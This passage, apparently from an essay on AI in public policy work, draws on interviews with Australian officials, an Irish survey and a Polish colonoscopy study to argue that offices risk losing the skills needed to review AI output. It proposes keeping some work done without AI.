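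Hart, Dickinson and colleagues (2025) found similar worries among senior Australian officials. For *The future of Generative AI in policy work*, they interviewed 37 officials from 22 state, territory and federal bodies between November 2024 and January 2025. The officials widely agreed that AI in policy work needs human oversight, but one said of Robodebt that the professional duties that should have stopped it "were already in place and not taken seriously". Another admitted to using ChatGPT on a personal iPad, so even an honest office may not have a full record of its AI use. The researchers found participants partly through professional networks and chose people who knew about AI in policy work, so the interviews show what such officials worry about, but not how common each problem is.

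The interviews also suggest how an office can lose the ability to review. Experienced staff increasingly use AI to take minutes and write first drafts of briefs, work that junior staff used to do and learn from. One official worried that people would defer to a tool because "maybe it knows something that I don't". Some executives responsible for overseeing AI had little experience of using it. Elsewhere, fewer than half of the 58 Irish public bodies surveyed for The Irish Times' *Government departments and agencies take mixed approach to AI, survey finds* (2025) had arranged any AI training by early that year.

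These are expectations, and nobody interviewed had measured a loss of skill. Medicine offers some direct evidence. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish clinics. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of them before the clinics introduced AI and in 22% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so something other than AI may have caused the drop, and looking for growths on a screen is very different from policy analysis. But the results suggest that experienced people can lose a skill within months, in addition to the risk that beginners may fail to learn it.

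The Australian officials wanted staff to keep their manual skills in case the AI systems failed. The need to review AI work is a stronger reason to keep those skills, because it arises every day. An analyst who has never prepared a winter plan may not think to ask whether hospitals are moving patients to a side ward to meet a target. A ministry could have its analysts write one note in ten without AI, and have juniors phone hospitals before they read a model's summary. The notes written without AI would take longer, and some would be worse than a model's draft.
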